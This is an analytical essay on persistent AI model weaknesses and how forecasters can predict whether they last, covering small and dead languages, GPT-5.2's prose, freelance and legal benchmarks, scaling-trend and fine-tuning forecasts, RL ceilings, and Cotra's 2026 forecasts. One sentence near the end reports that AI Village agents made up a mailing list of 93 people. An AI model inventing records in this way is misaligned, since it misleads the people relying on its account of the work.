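Suppose that improving a model in one language costs as much as training it for one occupation with 1,000 tasks, or $230,000 to $4.4 million, and that each speaker brings the developer $1 a year for two years. The developer would need 115,000 speakers to break even at the lowest cost and 2.2 million at the highest. A language with 10,000 speakers would bring in $20,000. With these invented revenues, a developer would not improve the model in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, even if it knew how.

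A low score in a small language doesn't prove that this is what happened, because languages with few speakers usually also have little text. The two explanations are easier to distinguish in languages that have unusually much or little text for their number of speakers. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers but a large written literature, while Hausa has tens of millions of speakers and much less text online. If models do better in Icelandic, the supply of text matters more than the size of the market. When two languages have equal amounts of text and models do better in the one with more speakers, developers are probably favoring the larger market. Income matters too, since a million poor speakers may bring in less revenue than 100,000 rich ones.

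Dead languages are an extreme case, with no native speakers and almost no new text. In *Things AI models can't (yet) do*, the blogger foimonkey tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Old English and Old High German. The models produced passable translations of known texts but did badly on verse the blogger had just written. They favored words that looked related over words with the right meaning, and they mixed dialects. GPT-5.2 rejected "heofoncandel" (heaven-candle), which appears in surviving Old English poetry.

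The best results came from giving Gemini a grammar book and a dictionary and telling it to check its work as it went. One blogger's impressions are weak evidence, and newer models may do better. But the blogger had learned Old English only recently, helped by a degree that covered medieval German. Since someone who has read far less than the models can still outperform them, the surviving texts must contain more than the models had learned from them.

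Google had already tried the same remedy on a living language, Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua. According to its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, Google gave the model a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

This turns a one-off cost into a running cost. If the books fill 400,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $3, processing them costs $1.20 each time, the price of eight words from a human translator who charges 15 cents a word. That is cheap for a long document but expensive for a text message. The method also requires a detailed grammar, which linguists haven't written for every language.

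For a language with few speakers but a good grammar book, the weakness is most likely uneconomic for a developer to train away but cheap for a user to reduce. If nobody has documented a language, a model lacks the information it would need, as does anyone who doesn't already speak the language. Someone would have to document it first, and a government or a university is more likely to pay for that than an AI company.

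### The prose of GPT-5.2

OpenAI has explained why one of its models wrote badly, which is unusual. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, a questioner told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman agreed and said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He said that with limited capacity, "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

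The weakness was clearly improvable, because an older model from the same company wrote better. It is less clear whether it was neglected or uneconomic to fix. Altman thought OpenAI had good reason to concentrate on technical skills. If work on coding earned more than the same effort on prose, fixing the prose was uneconomic for as long as that was true. But he also called the result a mistake, which suggests he thought a little more effort on writing would have been worth it. Too few uses can hardly be the reason the weakness remained, because nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT reads its prose.

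Running cost may also be part of the explanation. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $14 for GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 was much more expensive to run, and some of what readers liked about it may have come from its size. If so, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4.5's writing only by raising the running cost or finding a cheaper way to get the same quality.

Altman said he hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. It is hard to say whether they did, because readers mostly report impressions and disagree with one another. In AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5*, one commentator found the prose of a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, "a little less painful to read" but still advised against letting it write for anyone. Even Todd, who is optimistic about such work, thinks creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

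A better measure, proposed by Epoch AI, is to enter models in contests that people already judge, such as short story contests. Judges who don't know which entries come from a model would give it scores that can be compared with those of human entrants. The scores would also show whether experienced readers agree enough for a developer to train a model on their judgments.

### Whole freelance projects

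Most tests break work into small pieces, but the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) uses whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as designing a product or producing an animation. The AI system receives the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

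The best system passed 2.5 percent of projects at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The human reference is effectively 100 percent because each project's standard is the work the freelancer delivered. This is stricter than using a typical competent person as the standard, since a second freelancer would not always match the first.

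A model can be useful even if it fails most projects. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, a model's attempt costs $20, and the client spends $50 worth of time checking the result before paying a freelancer to redo any failures. Trying the model first saves money if it succeeds more than 14 percent of the time. With these invented prices, a year of progress took the client from an average loss of $57.50 per project, at a 2.5 percent success rate, to an average gain of $136.50, at 41.3 percent.

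The score doubled between two of Anthropic's models within a few months, which is hard to reconcile with an unimprovable weakness. Cost is also an unlikely reason for the remaining failures as a whole, given this improvement and the large market for freelance work, where clients have already put a price on every project. But the overall score averages many kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few specialities too small to justify training, or in steps that all projects share, such as inspecting the finished product.

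The ranking is different for whole legal jobs. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 41.4 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.6 percent, while Fable 5.2 scores 26.5 percent. Fable 5.2 therefore trails GPT-6 Astra by about ten points on law, though it scores about twice as high on freelance projects. A difference in general ability alone can't explain both results. The two companies may have chosen different training tasks, or the tests may have used scaffolds that suited one model better. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits if developers worry about their legal scores, but it has no obvious reason to favour either company.

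The strongest models are too expensive for some users. Downes (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that he could not afford to use Fable 5.2 for more than a few minutes at a time. Users like him have to work with weaker models, which still have weaknesses that the developer has already fixed in its more expensive ones.

### Faults the model doesn't notice

Mollick (2026) tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes that its unevenness is harder to describe now that it is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

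Mollick's best example is a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. He asked Fable to recreate it as something engaging. Fable made a website covering 35 works, and had other agents criticise every word and check claims against sources. Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was an accurate, joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable also explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

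Mollick isn't sure whether this was a weakness, a difference in taste, or a failure on his part to say what he wanted. Asking other people could help settle which it was. If 18 out of 20 readers found the first website dull, a competent designer would have noticed, so Fable's failure to notice would be a weakness. Developers could also train on judgments that clear. If the readers split evenly, only the instructions would need fixing.

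A model can miss much larger faults too. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, entered ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in a statistics contest from 2016. Contestants had to write one program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they could not see. The model wrote 20 programs from the same instructions. Three didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the human field, but none of the 20 matched the best human entries. Two others were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations on average. For comparison, statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

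Anyone who looked at those two results would have known that something had gone wrong. A person or model writing such a program can test it before submission on a few invented datasets with known answers. Taking the median estimate of several programs would also help, and would take more computing but no training. Five of the 17 programs that ran had extreme errors, so for each dataset the median of all 17 estimates must lie within the range of the other 12 programs' estimates. The contest therefore shows how unreliable a single attempt by a model from late 2025 could be. It's weaker evidence of what a newer model could do if it tested its own work.

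Developers have a strong economic reason to fix this kind of weakness. A model that noticed its own faults would save users time on nearly every long task, and the cost of the fix could be spread over all that use. Developers can train models to check for faults that can be measured, but people have to judge matters of taste, which is slower and more expensive. The weakness has probably lasted because it is difficult to train away, though public evidence doesn't show how hard developers have tried.

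Mollick's business experiment leaves a similar uncertainty, because it showed that Fable can plan a business but not whether it can run one. He told Fable to start a company that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects, having read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before Fable could run the business, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them good value. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week would be enough to make a real attempt.

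### How far outsiders can identify the cause

Developers seldom publish which tasks they trained their models on. Of the weaknesses above, only GPT-5.2's poor prose has been explained by the model's developer. The cause of poor clock reading is the next clearest, because researchers could themselves train models on clocks and see what changed. For small languages, freelance projects and unnoticed faults, at least two of the three explanations remain possible, and different parts of the same weakness may have different causes.

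GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than an earlier version at locating objects but worse at extracting single items from documents, which would be surprising if OpenAI had simply scaled everything up. The opposite rankings in law and freelance work also suggest that the companies made different choices. But these results don't show whether a company judged the weaker skill too expensive to improve or never considered it.

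Sometimes a weakness comes mostly from the way a model is run. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing only the scaffold. An outsider who trusted the first score could have spent a lot of effort working out why training had failed to remove the weakness.

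## Can lasting weaknesses be predicted from trends and small experiments?

An outsider who can't tell why a weakness persists can still try to forecast how it will change with larger models and more training. Forecasters have done this by extrapolating from past scores, running small training experiments, fitting curves to the early part of a training run, and looking at features of the task.

### Extending past scores

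In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) compared the benchmark scores of eight GPT-3 models of different sizes with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He then extended the trends to larger models. Loss falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so a forecaster can estimate the loss of a model that hasn't been built, then use the trend to estimate its benchmark score.

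Most of the benchmarks improved smoothly, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat among the smaller models and then rose very fast. Someone who had seen only the smaller models might have listed arithmetic as a lasting weakness. Tokens may have caused the delay, as they did with counting letters.

Finnveden (2023) later compared the projections with results from PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested such projections more systematically by fitting trends to earlier models and checking them against later ones. Average scores over many tasks were moderately predictable from the amount of computing. Scores on single tasks were less predictable, but the forecasts still beat chance and a simple average for each task.

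Predicting a lasting weakness means predicting a single task, which is the harder case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how many followed a regular trend such as

y = ae^(cx) + b,

where y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts a fixed sample of text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models got better at prediction, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

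The trend on a task can also differ between studies. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, and three of them showed different trends there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first study showed a trend across a wide range of models, but the second showed none because its models were too similar to one another. A forecaster who had only the second study could have wrongly concluded that better models would never improve on BoolQ.

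The 39 percent figure comes from one set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues think better measurement methods might raise it. Until then, a forecaster should check that a task's trend is regular before extending it.

### Progress that a score can hide

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the problem to how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. A model gives the correct answer some probability among all the text it could write. The tester compares that probability only with those of the listed wrong answers, and marks the model right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

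Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 percent and the most likely wrong answer 0.5 percent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. If a test takes the more probable answer as the model's choice, it marks the small model right and the larger model wrong, even though the larger model is four times as likely to write the correct answer.

The researchers measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI, the probability of the correct answer rose closely with the amount of computing for about 90 percent of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the available choices, this was true for only 40 percent of the questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

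A forecaster with access to a model's probabilities should therefore check them before trusting a flat score. If the probability of the correct answer keeps rising from one model to the next, the weakness may be shrinking even though the score hasn't moved. This check only works for questions with a known correct answer, so it wouldn't help with a business plan. Some sudden jumps also remain when probabilities are used. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used them on two multiple-choice tests and still found that models stayed near chance and then improved abruptly.

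### Training a weaker model on the task

Snell and colleagues asked whether models that fail at a task can be used to predict when later models will succeed. They took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from different points in pretraining, nearly all of which did no better than guessing. They then trained these copies further on examples of the task (fine-tuning), varying the number of examples.

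For each number of examples, scores stayed flat among the weakest copies and began to rise once pretraining loss was low enough. With more examples, the rise began in weaker copies. The researchers described this shift with the formula

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples, E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast when a model without special training would start to succeed, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

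When checked against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, all four forecasts were close. But the method could forecast further ahead on some tasks than on others. For exam questions and school mathematics, it worked from models trained with about a quarter of the computing that success required. For everyday knowledge and judging grammar, it needed models trained with about half. If a developer's training budget grew fourfold each year, that would give about a year's notice on the first two tasks and roughly six months on the others.

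Forecasts can extend much further ahead once models succeed at least some of the time. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. Lasting weaknesses are usually harder to forecast because current models fail almost completely at the relevant tasks.

The researchers also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of them. They forecast that such models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this without a larger model trained on the same data. The forecast also assumes that training methods stay the same, but developers have since added large amounts of RL on programming.

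Small experiments need careful tuning too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied settings such as how fast the model learns. When they tried four settings at each size, they found no trend in loss. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could extend it accurately. Small models were the most sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

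This tuning is affordable because the smallest models train in under an hour on one processor. At an assumed $3 an hour, 256 runs would cost less than $770. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, but predicting the loss may not reveal what those abilities will be.

### Estimating the price of a fix

Fine-tuning trials can also help estimate how much data targeted training would need. Suppose a model reads half of all shipping forms correctly and customers need 95 percent. Its accuracy rises to 60 percent after training on 100 labelled forms, 70 percent after 1,000 and 80 percent after 10,000. If each tenfold increase in forms continues to add ten points, reaching 95 percent will take about 316,000 forms.

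At $2 for each labelled form, the data would cost about $632,000. With the earlier gain of 40 cents per use, the fix would break even after 1.6 million uses, not counting the cost of computing. If an expert had to label each form for $200, the data would cost $63 million and breaking even would take 158 million uses. The model improves equally in both cases, so whether the weakness is worth fixing depends on the price of an example.

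If the same training had raised the score to only 51, 52 and 53 percent, the developer would need another 42 tenfold increases to reach 95 percent, which no budget could cover. The score might rise this slowly because the forms are missing some information, the training method is unsuitable, or the model is still too weak to learn from the examples. The developer can test the last explanation by repeating the trial on a stronger model. If the stronger model responds much better, waiting may be cheaper than buying more data.

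In the clock experiments, the same training helped GPT-4.1 far more with ordinary clocks than with thin-handed ones. Although ClockBench uses different clocks, GPT-5.6 Sol's later gains on it suggest that one model's poor response to training is weak evidence about its successors.

An experiment on one company's model may not predict how another's will respond either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Both improved on most mathematics tests. On a test of software tool use, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 22.7 percent, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6 percent. Outsiders can usually experiment only on open models, so they should try several before drawing conclusions about a commercial one.

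### When a model fails every time

An experiment that takes less compute is to give a model many attempts at a task without training it. RL makes successful attempts more likely, so a task the model never succeeds at is a candidate for a lasting weakness.

Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem before and after training. In one puzzle, Gemma had to deliver three coloured boxes, first moving the blue one to a neighbouring square. It failed every attempt before training but succeeded in 749 after training on mathematics alone.

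Most failures persisted after training. Before training, Gemma failed every attempt at 84 of 100 such puzzles, and after training it could solve 14 of those 84. Qwen initially failed every attempt at 139 of 377 programming problems, and training on mathematics and code made 12 of them solvable. So when a model fails every attempt at a problem, that is some evidence that the weakness will survive a short training run, though neither model was trained on the tested puzzles or problems.

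If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a task, its chance of success could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 0.2 percent, it would succeed about once in 500 attempts, which might be enough for a developer to start training if attempts were cheap to run.

The same training also created weaknesses. Qwen had solved one programming problem in 375 of its 1,024 attempts, but after training on mathematics and code, every program it wrote for that problem was too slow. In all, the trained model never solved 22 problems that it had sometimes solved before. Someone who tested only the trained model might have blamed the starting model for these failures.

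### Fitting a ceiling

Once RL has begun, a developer can try to predict where the gains will end. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the early results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the amount of computing used so far, and R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves. R₀ is the share it solved before RL. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as C increases. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

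Suppose two training recipes begin with a model that solves 20 percent of the problems, and B is 1 for both. The first recipe has a ceiling of 50 percent and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one processor. The second has a ceiling of 65 percent and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Score with the first recipe | Score with the second recipe |
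|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 47.3% | 57.5% |
| 100,000 | 49.7% | 64.1% |

After 1,000 GPU-hours, the two recipes perform equally well. A developer who chose the first because it improved slightly faster at first would later see progress almost stop near 50 percent, and might wrongly conclude that the model could never solve the remaining problems.

The ceilings in the real experiments also depended on the recipe. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the standard recipe had a fitted ceiling of 61 percent, and allowing much longer answers raised it to 64.5 percent. By the published curves, the recipe with longer answers improved more slowly, making about a third of its eventual gain in the first 8,000 GPU-hours, while the standard recipe made 90 percent. In another comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling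 from 52 to 61 percent. A larger model had a ceiling of 71 percent.

None of these changes made the test problems easier. The ceiling therefore depends on the recipe, including the model and its training data, and can't show that a task has an inherent limit.

In the method's longest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeated runs of a smaller version suggested that the estimated ceiling was accurate to within about two points. But the prediction depends on the formula used for the curve. A power law, another common formula, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem when fitted to the first half of the longer run.

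Cheng and colleagues tested the same S-shaped curve on two Qwen training runs. They fitted it to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, fitted the early results about as well and predicted the later part of one run better.

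The fitted ceilings depended heavily on the training data and how the researchers measured computing. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the ceiling was 36 percent when Qwen trained on mathematics and 47 percent when the researchers added 5,000 coding problems. Yet the same starting model scored 63 percent after imitating solutions written by a larger model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, one run had a ceiling of 48.5 percent when the researchers measured computing in GPU-hours and 38 percent when they counted training steps. The researchers warn that such figures don't establish what a model can reach in the long run.

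### Features of the task

A forecaster without access to training runs can still make predictions from the task itself. The best-known rule for doing this comes from Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's o1. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. For example, solving a Sudoku takes many tries, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly.

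NOTA6's *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (2026) summarizes Wei's argument that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Checking is easy when the task has an objectively right answer, each check takes seconds, a grader can check many attempts at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the grader can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

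Tasks can become easier to check. Once someone has prepared an answer key for a mathematics problem or written tests for a program, a computer can grade any number of attempts. Kim adds in *Rethinking verifiability* that a model can practise on related problems with known answers even when nobody has the answer to the one that matters. A task that is hard to check today may therefore still be teachable, though teaching it may take a lot of work.

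In *Asymmetry of Verification*, the investment firm Founder Collective uses Wei's rule to explain why models excel at competition mathematics but struggle to translate Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. But a fluent speaker can check a translation quite quickly. A more likely obstacle is the shortage of written Tlingit and of people who can read it, which suggests that forecasters should consider data and market size as well as ease of checking.

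| Feature | A weakness is more likely to last if | When this could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | An expert needs hours to judge each attempt | Somebody prepares answers or tests in advance |
| Available data | Few people have recorded the work itself | A program can generate examples |
| Size of market | Few people would use the fix | Training for a larger market improves the same skill |
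| Variation between workplaces | Each workplace needs separate training | The model can learn from a short briefing |
| Required accuracy | Even rare errors are unacceptable | A person or program can catch the errors cheaply |

How long a weakness lasts can depend heavily on how accurate the model needs to be. If each halving of the error rate costs ten times as much, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns, going from 10 percent errors to 0.1 percent costs about four million times as much. A model could then be good enough to suggest replies to emails many years before it was good enough to send payments unsupervised. But if a second program caught most of the wrong payments, the model would need much less improvement.

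No published study appears to have rated tasks on these features together and then recorded which tasks models improved on. The ranking of 894 occupations by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink could supply the ratings, since it already covers how easily a grader could check the work and how easily a computer could simulate it. Researchers would then need to measure progress on a sample of tasks from the top and bottom of the ranking. They should also compare the result with a simpler forecast based only on past scores, because developers may already have worked most on the tasks that rank highly.

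The evidence is mixed. Clock reading is easy to check and to practise, but models are still worse at it than people. Legal work is much harder to check, yet scores on Harvey's test rose within months. Tesla's self-driving system has improved more slowly than models in most other areas that METR compared. This fits the idea that high accuracy requirements delay progress, but driving differs from those areas in many other ways.

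We can't tell from the old lists of failures whether ease of checking matters, because they contain so few tasks that are hard to check. They do show that ease of checking isn't enough to predict when a weakness will be fixed, since the difficulty with learning reversed facts has persisted even though a program can grade the answers instantly. For now, these features are more useful for estimating what a fix would cost than for predicting when someone will fund it.

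### Telling an unimprovable weakness from an uneconomic one

Training trials are the best way to tell unimprovable weaknesses from uneconomic ones, but they can be conclusive only when they succeed. If targeted training removes the weakness on new examples, the weakness is improvable, and the developer can use the price of data and computing to judge whether fixing it is uneconomic. If the trial fails, the weakness could still be either kind, because a different training method or a stronger model might succeed.

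Before running a larger trial, a forecaster can give competent people the same inputs as the model. If they also fail, the inputs may lack necessary information. If they succeed, the inputs contain enough information, but a flat trend, a ceiling estimated by fitting a curve, or a thousand failed attempts still can't show that the model's weakness is impossible to reduce.

Trials can also suggest that a weakness persists because developers have neglected it. This is the most likely explanation when a few hundred cheap examples greatly improve a skill that many people would pay for.

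## How should a forecaster word a prediction that a weakness will last?

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published ten forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, about tasks she was fairly sure AI couldn't yet do. She gave five of the tasks about an 80 percent chance of becoming possible by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20 percent. Each forecast about a harder task was in effect a prediction that a weakness would last into 2027. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) scored all ten forecasts as they stood on August 13, with a lot of help from the models Fable and Sol.

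| Area | Task given about 80% | Verdict | Task given about 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a four-minute video with two characters and a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
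| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as ones she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

Some of these verdicts were easy to reach. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours. Several systems earned full marks at the Olympiad in July. At Slay the Spire, a card game, agents won six of ten runs on the easiest setting and none of 21 on a slightly harder one, even with software built for the game.

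Other verdicts depended on what Cotra had meant. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics by August, but several people told her the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she considered the forecast beaten "in spirit". The visual novel counted as probably done because people were selling games on Steam advertised as almost entirely AI-made, although she suspected most had needed more human work than a one-paragraph prompt.

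Even the wording of a forecast can change. The copy of the January post on the Effective Altruism Forum sets the standard for Slay the Spire 2 at a top player's win rate. The version that Cotra scored in August sets it at the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier to match. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping one dated text and listing any later changes.

Cotra estimated in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that, across the ten tasks, AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She does not appear to have published an updated score since. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, released in October, add to the evidence that AI can do the mathematics, but the forecast was about writing a publishable paper.

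### The birthday party

To meet the party forecast, an AI agent would have to find a suitable time, send invitations, track replies, order enough food and buy the cake and decorations, all within a budget and around the guests' dietary needs. Cotra thought AI could already do each part, yet she knew of nobody who had used it this way. Fable judged that someone probably had without anyone documenting it, while Sol judged that probably nobody had. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view, but thought it possible that an agent could manage the whole job only if a parent put more effort into the scaffold, and more money into computing, than anyone wants to for a child's party.

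Her January rules don't settle such a case. In a footnote, she allows the model a computing budget similar to what a person would charge for the task, whereas her August remark was about what a parent would want to spend. Suppose a party planner charges $200, a parent would pay $60 to avoid the work, and a model can do it for $150 (all invented figures). The model meets the January rule but is too expensive for the parent. Under the break-even rule, the weakness is uneconomic however many parties there are, because each use costs more to run than it is worth.

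Cotra expected the exact budget to matter little because, she reasoned in the same footnote, a model usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person. That seems right for a question with a short answer, but it is a less safe assumption for a job that lasts weeks, in which an agent has to reread its notes, chase replies and fix failed bookings.

The nearest precedents come from AI Village, an experiment that gives teams of agents open-ended goals. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* recounts how agents spent 33 days in 2025 on a public event in a park, which about 25 people attended. The agents also made up a mailing list of 93 people. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes a later group of agents preparing an event that more than 50 people had signed up for. But people who come to see what AI agents can do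 may forgive more mistakes than the parents of a child with a nut allergy would.

### Three linked questions

A forecaster could replace Cotra's single question with three that share one test. Families who are about to hold a party sign up, an independent tester draws 20 of them at random, and the model organises their parties. A party succeeds if it stays within budget, every guest gets food they can eat, and the host would have accepted the result from a paid planner. Human planners organise another 20 parties for comparison. If 18 of those succeed, a pass mark of 16 for the model would be reasonable.

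Twenty parties are enough to separate a good model from a mediocre one. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time would pass this test 96 percent of the time, while one that succeeds 60 percent of the time would pass 5 percent of the time. With a single party, the mediocre model would pass 60 percent of the time.

The forecaster then gives a probability for each of these questions:

- *Price limit:* Will a model that anyone can buy access to pass the test for no more than $60 a party, including computing, setting up the scaffold, and the host's time?
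- *Any price:* Will such a model pass with no limit on the running cost?
- *Dedicated training:* Will a model pass, with no limit on the running cost, if a developer may first train it to organise events?

Nobody can test an unlimited budget, so the forecaster should name the largest sum that the tester will try, such as $5,000 per party. A model that passes under the price limit also passes at any price, and a developer who is allowed to train a model can choose not to, so only four patterns of answers are possible.

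| Under the price limit | At any running price | After dedicated training | What the pattern indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No weakness at this price |
| No | Yes | Yes | Uneconomic to run, unless affordable training would make it cheaper |
| No | No | Yes | Uneconomic if the training costs more than it would earn, neglected if it costs less |
| No | No | No | Consistent with an unimprovable weakness, but also with poor training or missing information |

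The forecaster's probabilities for the three questions can't fall from one question to the next. If they are 40, 70 and 90 percent, the differences between them imply a 40 percent chance that there is no weakness, a 30 percent chance that the model can do the job but costs too much, a 20 percent chance that it could do the job only with training, and a 10 percent chance that even training would fail. Cotra's single forecast of 80 percent can't be divided this way.

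If the obstacle is running cost, it may not last long. If prices halved every eight months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for computation, a party that costs $150 to organise today would cost $60 in about eleven months. A forecaster who expects the weakness to last five years needs a reason why this task won't get cheaper, such as the expense of having people check the work.

When only a trained model passes, the forecaster needs to know what the training cost. If it cost $2.6 million and the developer would earn $5 a party after running costs, the developer would recover its money after 520,000 parties. Families hold far more parties than that, so if a fair share of parents would pay for the service, the weakness would probably count as neglected. A developer might never recover the same amount from a rare kind of ceremony.

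The dedicated-training question is the hardest to resolve, because developers may never run the training. When they do, they tend to choose tasks where they expect it to work, so the success rate on those tasks would be too optimistic for the tasks they avoided. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same difficulty for forecasts about elections. If voters choose a party because the economy is already bad, a bad economy afterwards doesn't show that the party caused it. To avoid this selection bias, researchers could pick tasks at random and pay for small fine-tuning trials on open models, though only a success would settle the question.

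### Criteria that somebody else can apply

In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025), Richard Ren and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, which builds benchmarks, published more than thirty forecasts with probabilities. They adapted many of the questions from the forecasting site Manifold. Some of their resolution criteria are worth copying, and others show what can go wrong.

One of the best examples is a forecast of an 85 percent chance that, by the end of 2029, AI will produce a number theory paper as good as those published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The standard is the journal's quality in 2025, so it can't change as AI improves. A named mathematician, Daniel Litt, judges the paper. The AI can't be given detailed guidance on the mathematics, and its computing can cost no more than $100,000 per paper.

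That limit keeps a developer from meeting the forecast by spending millions on one proof, but not by spending millions across many attempts. If a model makes 50 attempts at $100,000 each and one is good enough, that one cost $5 million. A price limit should therefore include the cost of the failed attempts and of finding the one that worked.

Ren and Khoja also gave a 40 percent chance that AI would be able to judge touch-move violations from video by the end of 2026. In tournament chess, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it. For the prediction to resolve as YES, the system must be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules, and it must miss fewer than 1 percent of blatant violations. It should also give reasonable grounds for its decision in over 90 percent of the cases that people find ambiguous. Members of the public or expert testers must first have had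 ample opportunity to look for real games that it misjudges.

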